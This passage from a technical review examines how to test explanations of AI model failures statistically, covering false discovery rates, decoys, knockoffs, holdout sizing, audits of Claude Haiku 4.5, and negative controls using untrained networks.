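When nothing is real, the FDR is the chance of reporting anything. On the LongBench v2 data, the FDR of Procedure A's discovery stage was therefore more than twice the 10% that the auditor asked for. BH's FDR would be exactly 10% if its p-values were independent and could take any value. With so few questions, they can take only certain values, which makes BH stricter than necessary.

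The holdout check removed most of the false reports, but it can't fully make up for a discovery stage that passes too many useless descriptors. A useless descriptor that applies to half of the 60 holdout questions in the LongBench v2 audit has roughly a one in four chance of showing a 10-point lift in the required direction. Useless descriptors that apply to fewer questions pass more often because their lifts vary more.

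### What more decoys change

Repantis and colleagues repeated the LongBench v2 replays with different numbers of decoys. They used the same shuffled errors each time and drew the smaller sets of decoys from the larger ones, so differences between the rows below come from the number of decoys. The last two columns come from the earlier calculation for 41 independent, useless descriptors. L/(L + K) is the chance that a descriptor has the highest score. The final column also accounts for the decoys that Procedure A allows to score above a lone finding.

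| Decoys (K) | Any discovery | Any finding after holdout | L/(L + K) | With permitted decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 40.4% | 16.8% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 22.6% | 8.4% | 29% | 29% |
| 200 | 14.1% | 5.2% | 17% | 17% |
| 500 | 12.5% | 4.6% | 8% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 9.8% | 3.7% | 4% | 11% |

With up to 200 decoys, the measured rate is somewhat lower than L/(L + K). Ties are one likely reason. With 55 discovery questions, a descriptor and a decoy often have the same lift, and Procedure A counts a tied decoy as having reached the threshold. Overlap between descriptors also lowers the rate, because overlapping descriptors provide fewer separate chances for a high lift to arise by luck than independent ones do.

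With 500 and 1,000 decoys, the measured rate is well above L/(L + K). A lone descriptor can pass even if one of 500 decoys outscores it, or two of 1,000. Allowing for this raises the calculated rates to 15% and 11%, again slightly above the measured rates. The same adjustment accounts for the measured rate of 11.0% in the linked-table audit, where L/(L + K) is only 5%. A lone finding there can pass even if two of the 200 decoys outscore it, which raises the calculated rate to 14%.

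The rates in the table fall steadily, but they come from only five values of *K*, none near the jump the calculation predicts between 409 and 410 decoys. Even with 1,000 decoys, the discovery stage made a false report about twice as often as BH.

### What shuffled errors cannot reveal

If a test wrongly treats related questions as independent, replaying it on freely shuffled errors cannot detect the problem, because the shuffling breaks up the clusters of errors within documents. The earlier test of "the document is long" makes a false report 26% of the time instead of 5%, but in such a replay the rate would drop to 5% or less and the test would look sound. Moving each document's complete set of errors to another document would keep the clusters intact and expose the problem.

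The replays also provide little evidence about audits in which some descriptors are real. Procedure A becomes more lenient as its list grows. In the linked-table audit, a lone finding can pass with at most two decoys above the threshold, but a list of six can pass with twelve. A useless descriptor therefore passes more easily when five real ones are already on the list, a situation that never occurs under the complete null.

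Every replay also used a library that the researchers had fixed beforehand, so neither the 4.6% nor the 23.0% applies when an auditor writes a 42nd descriptor after seeing the results.

Finally, shuffling reuses answers that the model gave to one version of each prompt. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) examines variation between prompt versions on real benchmark questions by comparing each language model with itself. Li and Ni scored each model under 16 prompt configurations, made from four wordings of the instructions and four orders of the answer options. They then compared the model's results on half of the configurations with its results on the other half, so any winner was false.

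A pooled comparison, which averages the results with and without solved examples in the prompt, produced a false winner 18.7% of the time. This can happen when a wording makes every question easier, and adding questions doesn't help because the new ones become easier too. Li and Ni propose naming a winner only if the difference is clear and in the same direction both with and without the examples. This rule produced a false winner 3.6% of the time. Some of the improvement probably comes from requiring two results to agree, which also makes true winners rarer.

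For every model, Li and Ni also estimated that at most 65% of the variation in difficulty between questions under a single prompt configuration would reappear under a different one. A descriptor may therefore have a real lift under the audited prompt that shrinks or disappears under another. Researchers can detect this by running the model again with new prompts, but not by shuffling the recorded errors.

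### How large a difference has to be

To measure power, Repantis and colleagues simulated audits with the same numbers of questions, descriptors and decoys as the real ones. Each descriptor applied to a random half of the questions. One descriptor raised the error rate from a baseline of 40%, and the others had no effect. The table shows how often JANUS confirmed the planted descriptor in 10,000 runs for each effect size.

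| Audit size | Discovery / holdout questions | 5-point difference | 10 points | 15 points | Difference needed for about 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 55 / 60 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |
| Linked tables | 80 / 80 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 75 / 75 | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |

The discovery stage is the main obstacle. With 55 questions and slices half that size, the largest of 100 decoy lifts is typically around 36 points. A descriptor with a true lift of 10 points reaches that level only if chance adds about 26 points, while one with a true lift of 46 points can usually reach it even if chance lowers its measured lift somewhat.

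The planted descriptor is missed partly because of the decoys and partly because 55 questions give little information about a 10-point difference. An auditor who tested only that descriptor, at the 5% level and with no correction for other tests, would still detect it about one time in ten.

In the LongBench v2 configuration, JANUS confirmed a real 10-point effect in 1.5% of runs, but made a false report in 8.5% of replays with no real effect. The two simulations used different libraries, so the comparison is rough. Still, if the only real effect in such an audit is about 10 points, a confirmed descriptor is more likely to be false than real.

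### Planning the holdout set

Repantis and colleagues give an approximate formula for the number of holdout questions needed. Let *p* be the error rate outside the slice, δ the true lift, *c* the smallest lift that the holdout check accepts, and π the share of questions in the slice. The number required is about

n = z² / (δ − c)² × [ (p + δ)(1 − p − δ)/π + p(1 − p)/(1 − π) ],

where z is 0.84 for an 80% chance of passing. The bracket measures how much the observed lift varies by luck, and δ − c is the margin by which the true lift exceeds the minimum.

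Suppose the model misses 40% of questions outside the slice and 60% inside it, the slice contains half the questions, and the minimum is 10 points. The bracket is 0.24/0.5 + 0.24/0.5 = 0.96, so

n = 0.708 / 0.01 × 0.96 ≈ 68.

For a lift of 15 points, the auditor would need about 277 questions, because the margin is half as large. If the slice contained only a tenth of the questions, even the 20-point lift would require about 189 questions. The power simulation gave every descriptor half the questions, so it overstates power for rare slices.

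Adding questions cannot raise the chance of confirming a true lift of exactly 10 points to 80%, because the observed lift falls below the 10-point minimum about half the time. For smaller true lifts, a larger holdout set makes confirmation less likely, because the observed lift tends to be closer to the true one. An auditor who cares about 5-point differences has to choose a lower minimum.

The formula covers only the holdout stage. With 60 holdout questions, an explanation with a 20-point lift would pass the holdout check nearly 80% of the time, but with 55 discovery questions and 100 decoys, it would reach that check only about 10% of the time.

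An empty report from an audit of this size therefore gives almost no information about moderate differences. In the LongBench v2 configuration, JANUS reported nothing in 91.5% of replays with nothing to find, and missed a real 10-point effect in 98.5% of runs. An empty report is evidence against a single 47-point difference in an evenly split descriptor, because JANUS would have confirmed one about four times in five. It gives no information about properties that the library left out.

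### Knockoffs built from the wrong distribution

For knockoffs, the main risk is that the auditor has the wrong model of how the descriptors vary together. Fan and colleagues simulated this by cutting correlated normal variables at fixed points to make yes/no features, then building the knockoffs as if those features followed a normal distribution. With 150 to 600 examples and 300 or 600 features, 40 of them real, the FDR ranged from 12.0% to 21.6% at a target of 20%.

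The choice of score mattered more for power. In one setting with 300 examples and 300 strongly correlated features, scores based on regression coefficients found every real feature, while those based on simple correlations found 30%. But Fan and colleagues gave the method the exact means and covariances when the features were independent, and otherwise estimated them from 100,000 additional examples. The results therefore show that assuming the wrong shape of distribution did little harm, but not what happens when the covariances are also wrong.

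*ARK* (Fan, Gao and Lv, 2023) estimated the covariances from the same 150 to 500 examples used for testing. With 400 features and a target of 20%, the FDR ranged from 14.2% to 21.1%. The paper also tested normal knockoffs on features with many more extreme values than a normal distribution has, and the FDR was 23.8% in the worst of eight settings and close to or below the target in the others. Each figure averages only 100 runs, so an excess of a point or two could be due to chance.

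These simulations used regression coefficients as scores, whereas a lift measures one descriptor at a time, like a simple correlation. *ARK* shows that its guarantee generally doesn't extend to simple correlations when the covariances are estimated from the same examples. The running example of long questions and lookups shows why. If the estimated overlap between the two is slightly too weak, the copy of "long question" will have a slightly lower lift than the original. More examples shrink this gap and the random variation in the lifts at the same rate, so the gap remains just as noticeable. Estimating the overlap from a much larger set of unanswered questions avoids the problem.

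Strong dependence between features is a more serious threat. In *When knockoffs fail*, Blain, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2024) found that standard knockoff generators often produce copies that are not interchangeable with the originals, especially when dependence is strong. They describe the resulting increase in false positives as "massive". They restored error control, both in simulations and in tests that combined real brain scans with simulated outcomes, by building each copy from a model that predicts the feature from all the others. They also offer a diagnostic that trains a classifier to look for differences that would be absent if the copies were valid.

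Dependence among features can leave the auditor with nothing to report, as near-duplicates can. The *Rejoinder* (2019) to a discussion of knockoffs in genetics describes a simulation in which some features were almost exact combinations of others. Gaussian knockoffs had no power in that simulation, but knockoffs built from the correct genetic model had some.

### Conditional tests with the wrong redraws

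A wrong distribution can make a conditional randomization test either too lenient or too strict. In the running example, the correct redraws assign "long question" with probability 80% to questions that need several lookups and 20% to the rest. Their lifts centre on the observed 30 points. If the auditor uses 70% and 30%, the redrawn lifts centre on 20 points, and with 2,000 questions the test would almost always report the useless descriptor. Collecting more data makes this false report more likely, because the redrawn lifts cluster more tightly around the wrong value. If the auditor uses 90% and 10% instead, the redrawn lifts centre on 40 points, and the test would almost never report the descriptor.

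Simulations in *Conditional Randomization Rank Test* (2021) produced both false positives and false negatives. In *Learning to Increase the Power of Conditional Randomization Tests* (2022), the FDR exceeded its target only when the redrawn features scored poorly on a measure that compares their covariances with those of the original features. An auditor can calculate such a measure without knowing which descriptors are real.

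*The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (2018) proves that the false-report rate can exceed its nominal level by at most the total variation distance between the true and assumed distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If the distance is 0.03, a 5% test makes a false report at most 8% of the time. But the distance is measured over the whole column of labels, so small errors about each question add up. The proof also requires the auditor to choose the assumed distribution without using the data under test. The paper's method rearranges the observed labels instead of drawing new ones, favouring arrangements that the assumed distribution makes likely. In the paper's simulations, this often gave far fewer false positives than drawing new labels.

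Another variant first predicts the outcome from the other features, then tests whether the remaining feature explains what is left. *Fast and Powerful Conditional Randomization Testing via Distillation* (2020) tried this on a feature with whole-number values, but drew the replacement values from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. With 800 examples and 800 features, the false-positive rate stayed below its nominal level. However, the prediction step can reduce the test's power. Reyero Lobo and colleagues simulated a feature that affected the outcome and a closely correlated one that did not. The second feature helped to predict the outcome so well that little of the first feature's signal remained, and the test had low power.

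A test can miss nearly all the important features even when it uses the correct replacement distribution. Burns and colleagues used known replacement distributions and a target FDR of 20% to test their two methods for explaining individual model outputs. The highest FDR was 21.2%. But when the features were correlated and the model responded only to pairs of extreme values, the Interpretability Randomization Test found none of the important features, and the One-Shot Feature Test found at most 2.5% of them.

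Their image experiments show that a poor replacement can mislead the test. In a photograph of an airship, a generative model replaced a patch of empty sky with something unrealistic. The classifier's probability for "airship" fell from 97% to 81%, so the test selected the sky as important.

Romano and colleagues recommend a method that an auditor can use to check for such problems. The auditor keeps the real descriptor labels but replaces the model's errors with artificial ones, generated by a known rule such as "fail 60% of the time if the question needs several lookups, and 10% otherwise". The auditor then builds the knockoffs as usual, runs the test and counts the false reports, repeating this many times. The library keeps its real overlaps and rare slices. Unlike the JANUS replays, it contains both real and useless descriptors. The same check would work for Procedure A or BH. The results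 depend on the chosen rule, so the auditor should try several, including some in which failures cluster by document.

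## Audits of real models: what survived the tests

Repantis and colleagues used JANUS to audit Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, on three sets of questions. They wrote one set themselves and deliberately made some of its questions harder, so they knew at least one pattern that JANUS should find. The other two sets came from public benchmarks, where nobody knows the true patterns.

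### A difficulty built into the questions

Each of the 160 questions in the first set asked for a renewal code from a document made of linked tables. In the easy version, one table gave the code for each project. In the "long chain" version, the model had to look up the project's vendor, then the vendor's subsidiary, then the subsidiary's code.

The researchers varied four other properties. Some questions were indirect, naming a staff badge instead of a project, which added two lookups. Some documents had distracting rows with the same or similar names, some had the needed rows near the ends of the tables ("late rows"), and some presented the tables as running text. The library contained all five properties and five combinations of them.

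The model missed 58 questions. In several cases it stopped partway along the chain and returned the vendor or the subsidiary instead of the code. JANUS used half the questions to find descriptors and held out the other half to check them, and it confirmed six. The slice sizes below follow from the published error rates.

| Descriptor | Questions in slice | Error rate inside | Error rate outside | Discovery lift | Holdout lift |
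|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | 80 | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain, indirect | 40 | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect, similar names | 20 | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain, similar names | 40 | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain, running text | 40 | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
| Late rows | 80 | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

The three largest discovery lifts shrank on the holdout set and the three smallest grew, as expected when luck affects the ranking. The average lift fell only from 41 points to 38.

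Five of the six findings are versions of one pattern, the presence of a long chain. JANUS confirmed all five descriptors in the library that included a long chain, but only one of the other five. The number of findings therefore depends on how many long-chain combinations the researchers happened to include.

The audit doesn't show that any of these combinations matters beyond the long chain itself. Among the 80 long-chain questions, the model missed 72.5% of the indirect ones and 57.5% of the others. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. The model made slightly fewer errors on questions with similar names (62.5% against 67.5%), and also on those written as running text.

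The evidence for the long chain is much stronger, with 52 errors on the 80 long-chain questions and six on the other 80. The researchers set the number of lookups themselves, and the published rates suggest that they balanced it against the other properties, so this comparison is close to an experiment. But long chains also use three tables instead of one, so the audit cannot separate the effect of extra lookups from that of extra tables.

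The 57.5-point difference is also well above the 36 or 37 points that JANUS needed in simulations to find a single planted effect reliably, so finding it is little evidence of how JANUS would perform on a subtler weakness.

### Why a corrected test found more than an uncorrected one

BH with a 10% limit selected the same six descriptors in the discovery set. An ordinary test at the 5% level selected only four, even though it did not correct for the number of descriptors. BH can select more because its threshold rises with the rank of the p-value. For the sixth smallest of ten p-values, the threshold is 6 × 0.10/10 = 0.06, so the fifth and sixth must have been between 0.05 and 0.06.

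A 10% limit on the FDR allows an average of 0.6 false reports in a list of six. Ten useless descriptors tested at a cut-off of 0.06 would produce the same average.

Stricter rules selected fewer descriptors. BH with a 5% limit selected two, and max-T at the 5% level selected three. Max-T applies a single cut-off to all the lifts, so the three descriptors it selected must be the ones with the largest discovery lifts, and all three involve a long chain. It left out the late rows descriptor, which had the smallest lift of the six.

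The "late rows" descriptor may have failed because the discovery set was small. A single test of it on all 160 questions would give a p-value below 0.001, low enough to survive a Bonferroni correction for ten descriptors. Holding back half of the questions gives an auditor a separate check, but it makes real patterns harder to select.

### Two benchmarks with nothing to report

On MuSiQue, the model missed 66 of 150 questions even though every paragraph it needed was in the prompt. The library had seven descriptors, such as the number of facts to combine, the length of the question and the distance between the relevant paragraphs. On LongBench v2, only 115 of the 503 questions met the limits on format and length, all from the benchmark's short category, and the model missed 59 of these. The 41 descriptors covered properties such as the type of question, the subject and how many numbers the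 text contained.

No rule selected any descriptor on either benchmark, not even the uncorrected 5% test. That test would pass up to two of 41 useless descriptors on average, so LongBench v2 showed no more apparent patterns than chance would produce. Both audits were too small to rule out moderate differences.

The slice-search tool SliceLine nevertheless found groups with high error rates in the same answers.

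| Audit | Overall error rate | Error rates in SliceLine's slices |
|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 36% | 88–95% |
| MuSiQue | 44% | 55–57% |
| LongBench v2 | 51% | 85–93% |

The worst LongBench v2 slice, with a 93% error rate, contained questions with a short text, many words in common between the question and the text, and few names or similar phrases. If each of these three properties split the 115 questions evenly, about 14 questions would have all three. A slice of that size would have 13 errors, and a random set of 14 questions would have at least 13 errors about once in 1,500 draws. But one of the LongBench v2 analyses used 34 yes/no properties, which define about 50,000 slices of up to three conditions. Even if only a fraction of these contain about 14 questions, a search should find several with an error rate this high by chance.

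The linked-table audit had a slice with a similar error rate, 95%, but there is much better evidence that this one reflects a real pattern. The error rates alone don't show which slice to believe. The linked-table slice contained questions with a long chain, rows that were not late, and tables that were not in running text. Without the last condition, the error rate was 88%. With the properties balanced, the model missed only about 43% of long-chain questions with late rows. The JANUS library did not include this combination, so the slice search found something useful that JANUS could not have reported.

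### A descriptor that faded

The LongBench v2 descriptor whose lift fell from −36 points to −5 came from a separate analysis with a different split and 34 eligible descriptors. Repantis and colleagues first counted the descriptors with a discovery lift of at least 10 points in either direction and found 20. With 57 discovery questions, a useless descriptor has roughly a 45% to 60% chance of such a lift, depending on the size of its slice, so about 15 to 20 of 34 useless descriptors would reach that threshold by chance.

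The researchers then required a lift above 32 points, which was larger than the lifts of 95% of the decoys. Only one descriptor, a high density of names and similar phrases, passed. The model's error rate was 36 points lower on these questions. The exact p-value was 0.008, which would be convincing if only this descriptor had been tested. But with 34 independent useless descriptors, the smallest p-value would be at least that low about a quarter of the time. After the BH adjustment, the p-value was 0.28.

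On the 58 holdout questions, the lift was −5 points, below the required 10. The margin of error on a holdout set this small is about 26 points either way, so the true lift could be −20 points or zero.

The holdout check would have been a poor filter on its own. Three of the 20 descriptors with large discovery lifts passed it, but about a quarter of useless descriptors would also pass, so about five of 20 could pass by chance.

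### Dividing the same answers again

To see how much the results depended on the split, Repantis and colleagues divided each set of answers into discovery and holdout halves in 200 new ways. JANUS confirmed at least one explanation in all 200 splits of the linked-table audit, but in only three for MuSiQue and six for LongBench v2. In the linked-table audit, it confirmed "long chain" in all 200 splits, the combination with indirect questions in 198, the one with similar names in 179, late rows in 144, the combination with running text in 138, and the three-way combination in 132.

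The count for the three-way combination is low partly because of the eligibility rule. The rule requires at least eight questions in each half, but the slice has only 20, so about a quarter of random splits fail it.

These 200 splits show that the main results did not depend on one lucky division of the questions. A replication would need new questions, because all the splits use the same answers. Any two discovery sets of 80 questions share about 40. More importantly, a pattern that arose by chance in the full set of 160 will keep reappearing however an auditor divides it. A useless descriptor that happened to have a lift of −28 points over all the questions would pass about as often as late rows did.

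### Knockoffs for features inside a model

Researchers have also used artificial copies to test explanations based on a model's internal workings. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations. Each number usually responds to several unrelated things, so it is hard to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rebuild these lists from a much larger set of features, using only a few at a time. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a word or theme.

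Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to features of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The autoencoder had 32,768 features for one layer, and Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. A penalised logistic regression used the 512 features and their copies to predict whether people had labelled each of 4,096 film-review sentences positive or negative. W was the size of a feature's coefficient minus that of its copy. With a 10% limit, knockoff+ selected 129 features. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious.

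The copies do not meet the conditions for exact FDR control. Enkhbayar acknowledges in the abstract that they come from a normal approximation, but says in the introduction that the guarantee does not assume normality. One of the top-ranked features is zero on about 95% of the sentences, whereas a normally distributed copy is almost never exactly zero, so the two are not interchangeable. The actual FDR may still be close to 10%, since Fan and colleagues found that normal copies worked reasonably well for yes/no features. But their proof requires W to depend only on means and covariances, and a logistic regression score depends on more than those.

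Even with perfect copies, the result would not show that at most 10% of the 129 features are false, because the FDR is an average.

The figure of 75% noise has a different problem, because an informative feature can go unselected when the test lacks power. Of the 512 features, 332 had a positive W, so at most 180 had a negative one. Useless features should be positive and negative equally often, so they would account for at most about 180 of the positive scores. That leaves roughly 150 informative features, more than the 129 selected. A feature can also be conditionally useless because a similar feature carries the same information.

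A negative W is no evidence that a feature is misleading, because useless features get one half the time by design, and among up to 180 negative scores some have to be the lowest. Enkhbayar nevertheless describes the features with the most negative scores, from −0.297 to −0.445, as misleading patterns that a simple correlation test would wrongly select. Since the knockoff+ rule selected 129 features, at most 11 can have scored −0.158 or lower, the negative of the cut-off.

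Two other statistics in the study are also weak evidence. The average W of the selected features is 5.4 times the average size of W among the rest. Enkhbayar treats ratios above 2 or 3 as meaningful, but selecting the top quarter of values drawn from pure normal noise gives a ratio of about 2. The regression's accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the sentences used to fit it, so it doesn't show how well the features would predict sentiment in new sentences.

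The null hypothesis concerns human sentiment labels. A selected feature helps predict whether a person called a sentence positive, even when the other 511 features are known. This doesn't show that Pythia-70M uses the feature, and the study did not examine the model's mistakes. An auditor could adapt the method to study mistakes by replacing the sentiment labels with a record of whether the model answered each question correctly.

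### What people conclude from groups of failures

The 2023 study by Johnson and colleagues tested explanations that people wrote for groups of images. Each group came from Domino, from PlaneSpot, or from a random draw of the model's failures. The model detected objects in everyday photographs, and the study covered five of them: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Each of the 15 participants saw 12 groups of 20 images, without knowing where each group came from, and wrote one hypothesis per group, such as "broccoli on pizza".

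To check each hypothesis, the researchers used an image-search model to find matching photographs and confirmed the matches by hand. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the audited model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 points lower than on a comparison sample of the same object. They found enough images to test 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Range across three ways of finding and comparing images |
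|---|---|---|
| Random failures | 35% | 20–48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41–67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53–89% |

The three sources ranked in the same order under every method, but the percentages depended heavily on how the researchers found and compared the images. Only Domino's advantage over random failures was clearly significant. The test treated the hypotheses as independent, although three people described each group and each person wrote 12 hypotheses. Even if this dependence doubled the variance, the 38-point gap would still be almost three standard errors.

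The random groups contain real failures, so they are not decoys in the sense used for JANUS. A participant who notices that many of the objects are partly hidden may have found a real weakness, so the 35% measures what people can learn from unsorted failures. To measure how often people see patterns where none exist, the researchers would have had to mark random images as failures regardless of how the model did on them.

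For groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, the correlation between the number of images that matched a hypothesis and whether it was correct was 0.06. Hypotheses that matched at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses. The sample was too small to rule out a weak relationship, but there was no sign of the strong one assumed in earlier evaluations.

Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the tools look for images with many errors, so they may pick out the failures within a category on which the model does well overall. Yang and colleagues note that a model that does badly on such a slice often does not do badly on the whole category.

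Three people described each group from either tool. Their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the groups and all different for 30%.

The further images used in this check came from the same test set as the groups, and the paper does not report whether the researchers excluded images that participants had already seen. Since the tools choose images with many errors, any overlap would make hypotheses look more accurate than they are.

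### Later evaluations

Few later studies check whether people's explanations of failures are correct. The user study in *HiBug2* asked four practitioners which of two tools they preferred, on criteria such as coherence and usefulness. For ProbeLLM, Huang and colleagues describe a protocol in which annotators judge whether a written description fits a cluster of failures. A description can fit perfectly even if the model does just as badly on everything else. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* considers whether a developer could act on a slice. In one test, Domino's top slice contained 64% of all the objects the model missed, which is too broad to suggest what to fix.

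Other researchers compare a tool's output with known answers. Zhang and colleagues had experts define 42 kinds of failure in object detection and segmentation, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. On the detection tasks, the tool GH-ESD had a precision of 0.73 among its ten top-ranked results, against 0.63 for the best rival. But wherever an error did not belong to one of the defined kinds, the researchers replaced the model's prediction with the correct answer. This removed the scattered errors that could form a pattern by chance, so the benchmark cannot measure how well a tool avoids reporting such patterns.

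*Searching for What Matters* (2026) tests AI agents on datasets with planted relationships, though the relationships do not concern model errors. The best agent, HypAgent, found 51% of them and had a precision of 0.47, so more than half of its hypotheses were wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a precision of 0.31.

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to the 2023 study and covers changes in behaviour during training. The team trained a language model to play the board game Diplomacy and collected hypotheses about how its play changed. Three AI judges then guessed which of two short extracts came from later in training, with and without seeing a hypothesis. The judges guessed significantly better when shown the hypothesis for 21% of the hypotheses that a language model wrote from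 summaries, 45% of those based on single sparse autoencoder features, and 90% of those based on groups of features.

Human experts had rated the hypotheses from summaries highly, so this is another case in which plausibility did not predict usefulness. The 90% figure should be treated with caution, however, because in one of the two sampling methods, apparently the one behind these figures, the researchers chose one extract because it showed the behaviour in the hypothesis and drew the other at random. If the hypothesis is that the model asks more questions late in training, the late extract will contain questions even if the model asked just as many at the start. A judge who has read the hypothesis will then identify the late extract correctly, so a hypothesis that describes no real change could pass the test. Adding hypotheses about behaviours that did not change would show how often that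 happens.

Before testing an explanation, researchers have to decide which examples it covers. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, sorted 1,546 wrong answers to maths problems into kinds of failure, using an AI model to look for evidence of each kind. About half of the answers had evidence for more than one kind, and the program assigned whichever of these it checked first. For Claude Haiku 4.5, "noticed a condition, then dropped it" was the most common kind, at 66% of failures. When Beesetty reversed the order of two checks, "began correctly, then made a mistake that spread" became the most common, at 54%. The top kind changed in the same way for 11 of the 12 models.

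Native speakers of the 11 languages agreed almost perfectly with the AI model about which answers were wrong. Their agreement about whether a model had noticed and dropped a condition was barely better than chance, scoring 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the disagreement came from differences in the instructions. When the AI model received the same wording as the human reviewers, its agreement with a second group of native speakers rose from 0.15 to 0.64, close to the 0.66 between the two human groups. A permutation test that shuffles errors cannot reveal a problem like this because it does not check the labels.

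### A permutation test with fixed clusters

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) looks for kinds of failure by grouping tasks mainly by which of 18 models fail on them. It sorted 1,253 tasks that at least one leading model had failed into 25 clusters. The *silhouette* measures how distinct the clusters are by comparing each task's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one. On a scale from −1 to 1, the clusters scored only 0.12, or 0.14 in a second run with 23 clusters.

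Saban tested the second run by shuffling each model's passes and failures across the tasks 1,000 times. This kept each model's pass rate but removed any tendency for models to fail on the same tasks. The silhouette averaged −0.085 on the shuffled data and never reached 0.14, so the p-value was below 0.001.

The clustering program fitted the cluster labels to the real data, and the test applied those same labels to every shuffled dataset. The labels would score worse on shuffled data even if the real data contained no meaningful clusters, because clustering programs find groups in random data too. A fair comparison would rerun the whole clustering procedure on each shuffled dataset, just as max-T finds the largest lift again after every shuffle. Saban says that repeating it 1,000 times would take too much computation and would not change the conclusion, but 99 repetitions would be enough for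 a p-value of 0.01.

Even if the clustering were rerun, the test could reject its null hypothesis merely because models tend to fail on the same hard tasks. Some tasks are harder than others, and Saban classes 836 of the 1,253 as universal failures, but shuffling each model's results separately removes these differences in difficulty. A test for distinct kinds of failure would need shuffles that preserve both the number of models that fail on each task and each model's pass rate.

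Missing results also make some tasks look artificially similar. Twelve of the models had no results for three of the six benchmarks, and Saban filled each gap with the model's average. Each of these models therefore has the same value for every task in those three benchmarks, which makes the tasks resemble one another whether or not they involve similar failures. Shuffling across all the tasks also breaks up this pattern, while shuffling only within each benchmark would preserve it.

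## Runs where nothing should be found

The JANUS replays with shuffled errors were negative controls because they ran the whole analysis, including every selection step, on data with nothing to find. Such a run tests the method, so a bad result casts doubt on every finding the method has produced. The test in *FailureScope* was not a negative control, because it reused clusters fitted to the real data.

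Auditors can borrow tests from two fields. Interpretability researchers run their methods on untrained networks. Proteomics researchers hide decoys, which are sequences that cannot be in the sample, among sequences that might be, so they can test a method while using it to look for real findings.

### The salmon and the untrained network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using a standard analysis of the time, they found points in the salmon's brain whose signal significantly predicted the emotional situations, because they had tested a great many points without correcting for their number. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that explanations of neural networks have a similar problem with deeper causes.

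Their counterpart to the salmon is BERT, a language model, with all its weights set at random. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged its internal representations over the words of each sentence, and looked for the reviewer's opinion in the averages. Several principal components (the main directions in which the representations vary) correlated with whether a review was positive or negative. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the representations, also predicted the opinion better than chance on sentences it had not been trained on.

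The correlations may be due to chance, as with the salmon. With 300 sentences there are up to 299 components, and about 15 useless ones would pass at the 5% level. The probe's success probably comes from the words in the sentences instead. Even an untrained network responds differently to different words, so sentences containing "wonderful" and "terrible" produce different averages, and a probe can learn the difference. That difference is real and would recur in new reviews, so no correction for multiple testing would remove it.

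### A test against untrained networks

Méloux and colleagues therefore propose comparing a trained network with randomized ones. The researcher applies the whole method to the trained network and records a score, such as the probe's accuracy, then does the same for *B* randomized versions of the network. If *b* of these versions score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is (1 + *b*)/(*B* + 1), the same formula as for random shuffles.

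The December 2025 version of the paper, since revised, applied this test to probes on three tasks, with 20 randomized networks for each.

- **Opinions in 1,000 film-review sentences.** Probes on every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing. No layer was significantly better than the randomized networks, although the gap tended to widen in later layers.
- **Parts of speech in 500 sentences.** Only BERT's middle layers were significantly better than the randomized networks, and the advantage was much smaller than it had been over a simple baseline.
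- **The latitude and longitude of places.** This experiment used Pythia-160M, a small language model, and kept its trained word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words at the input) while randomizing the later layers. The embeddings alone already predicted location far better than guessing. By the final layers, the trained network was also clearly better than the randomized ones.

With 20 randomized networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a trained network passes at the 5% level only if it beats all of them. In the film-review task, at every layer, at least one untrained network must therefore have matched trained BERT. That does not prove that BERT learned nothing about opinions. The test also had too few randomized networks for a search across BERT's 12 layers. With a Bonferroni correction for 12 tests, a layer could pass only if there were at least 239.

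A researcher can run a negative control on the comparison as well. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) examines claims that circuit models with an animal's real brain wiring outperform models with scrambled wiring. It labels one scrambled network "real" and compares it with the other scrambled ones. An auditor could likewise replace the trained network with an untrained one. A test at the 5% level should then show a difference no more than 5% of the time.

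### Better than which chance?

The film-review probes did much better than guessing but no better than probes on untrained networks. So a claim that an explanation is "better than chance" is incomplete unless the auditor says what was randomized.

| What the researcher randomizes | What a significant result means |
|---|---|
| The labels | The representations carry some information about the label |
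| All the network's weights | The trained network carries more of it than untrained networks of the same design |
| All weights except the word embeddings | The trained layers add something to the embeddings |
| The direction inside the network that the researcher alters | The chosen direction has more effect than a typical one |

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses two of these comparisons in an experiment that alters a model's internal state. One uses a random direction with the usual statistical properties to test whether almost any change of that kind would affect the output. The other puts shuffled labels through the same fitting procedure to test whether the procedure alone would produce the effect.

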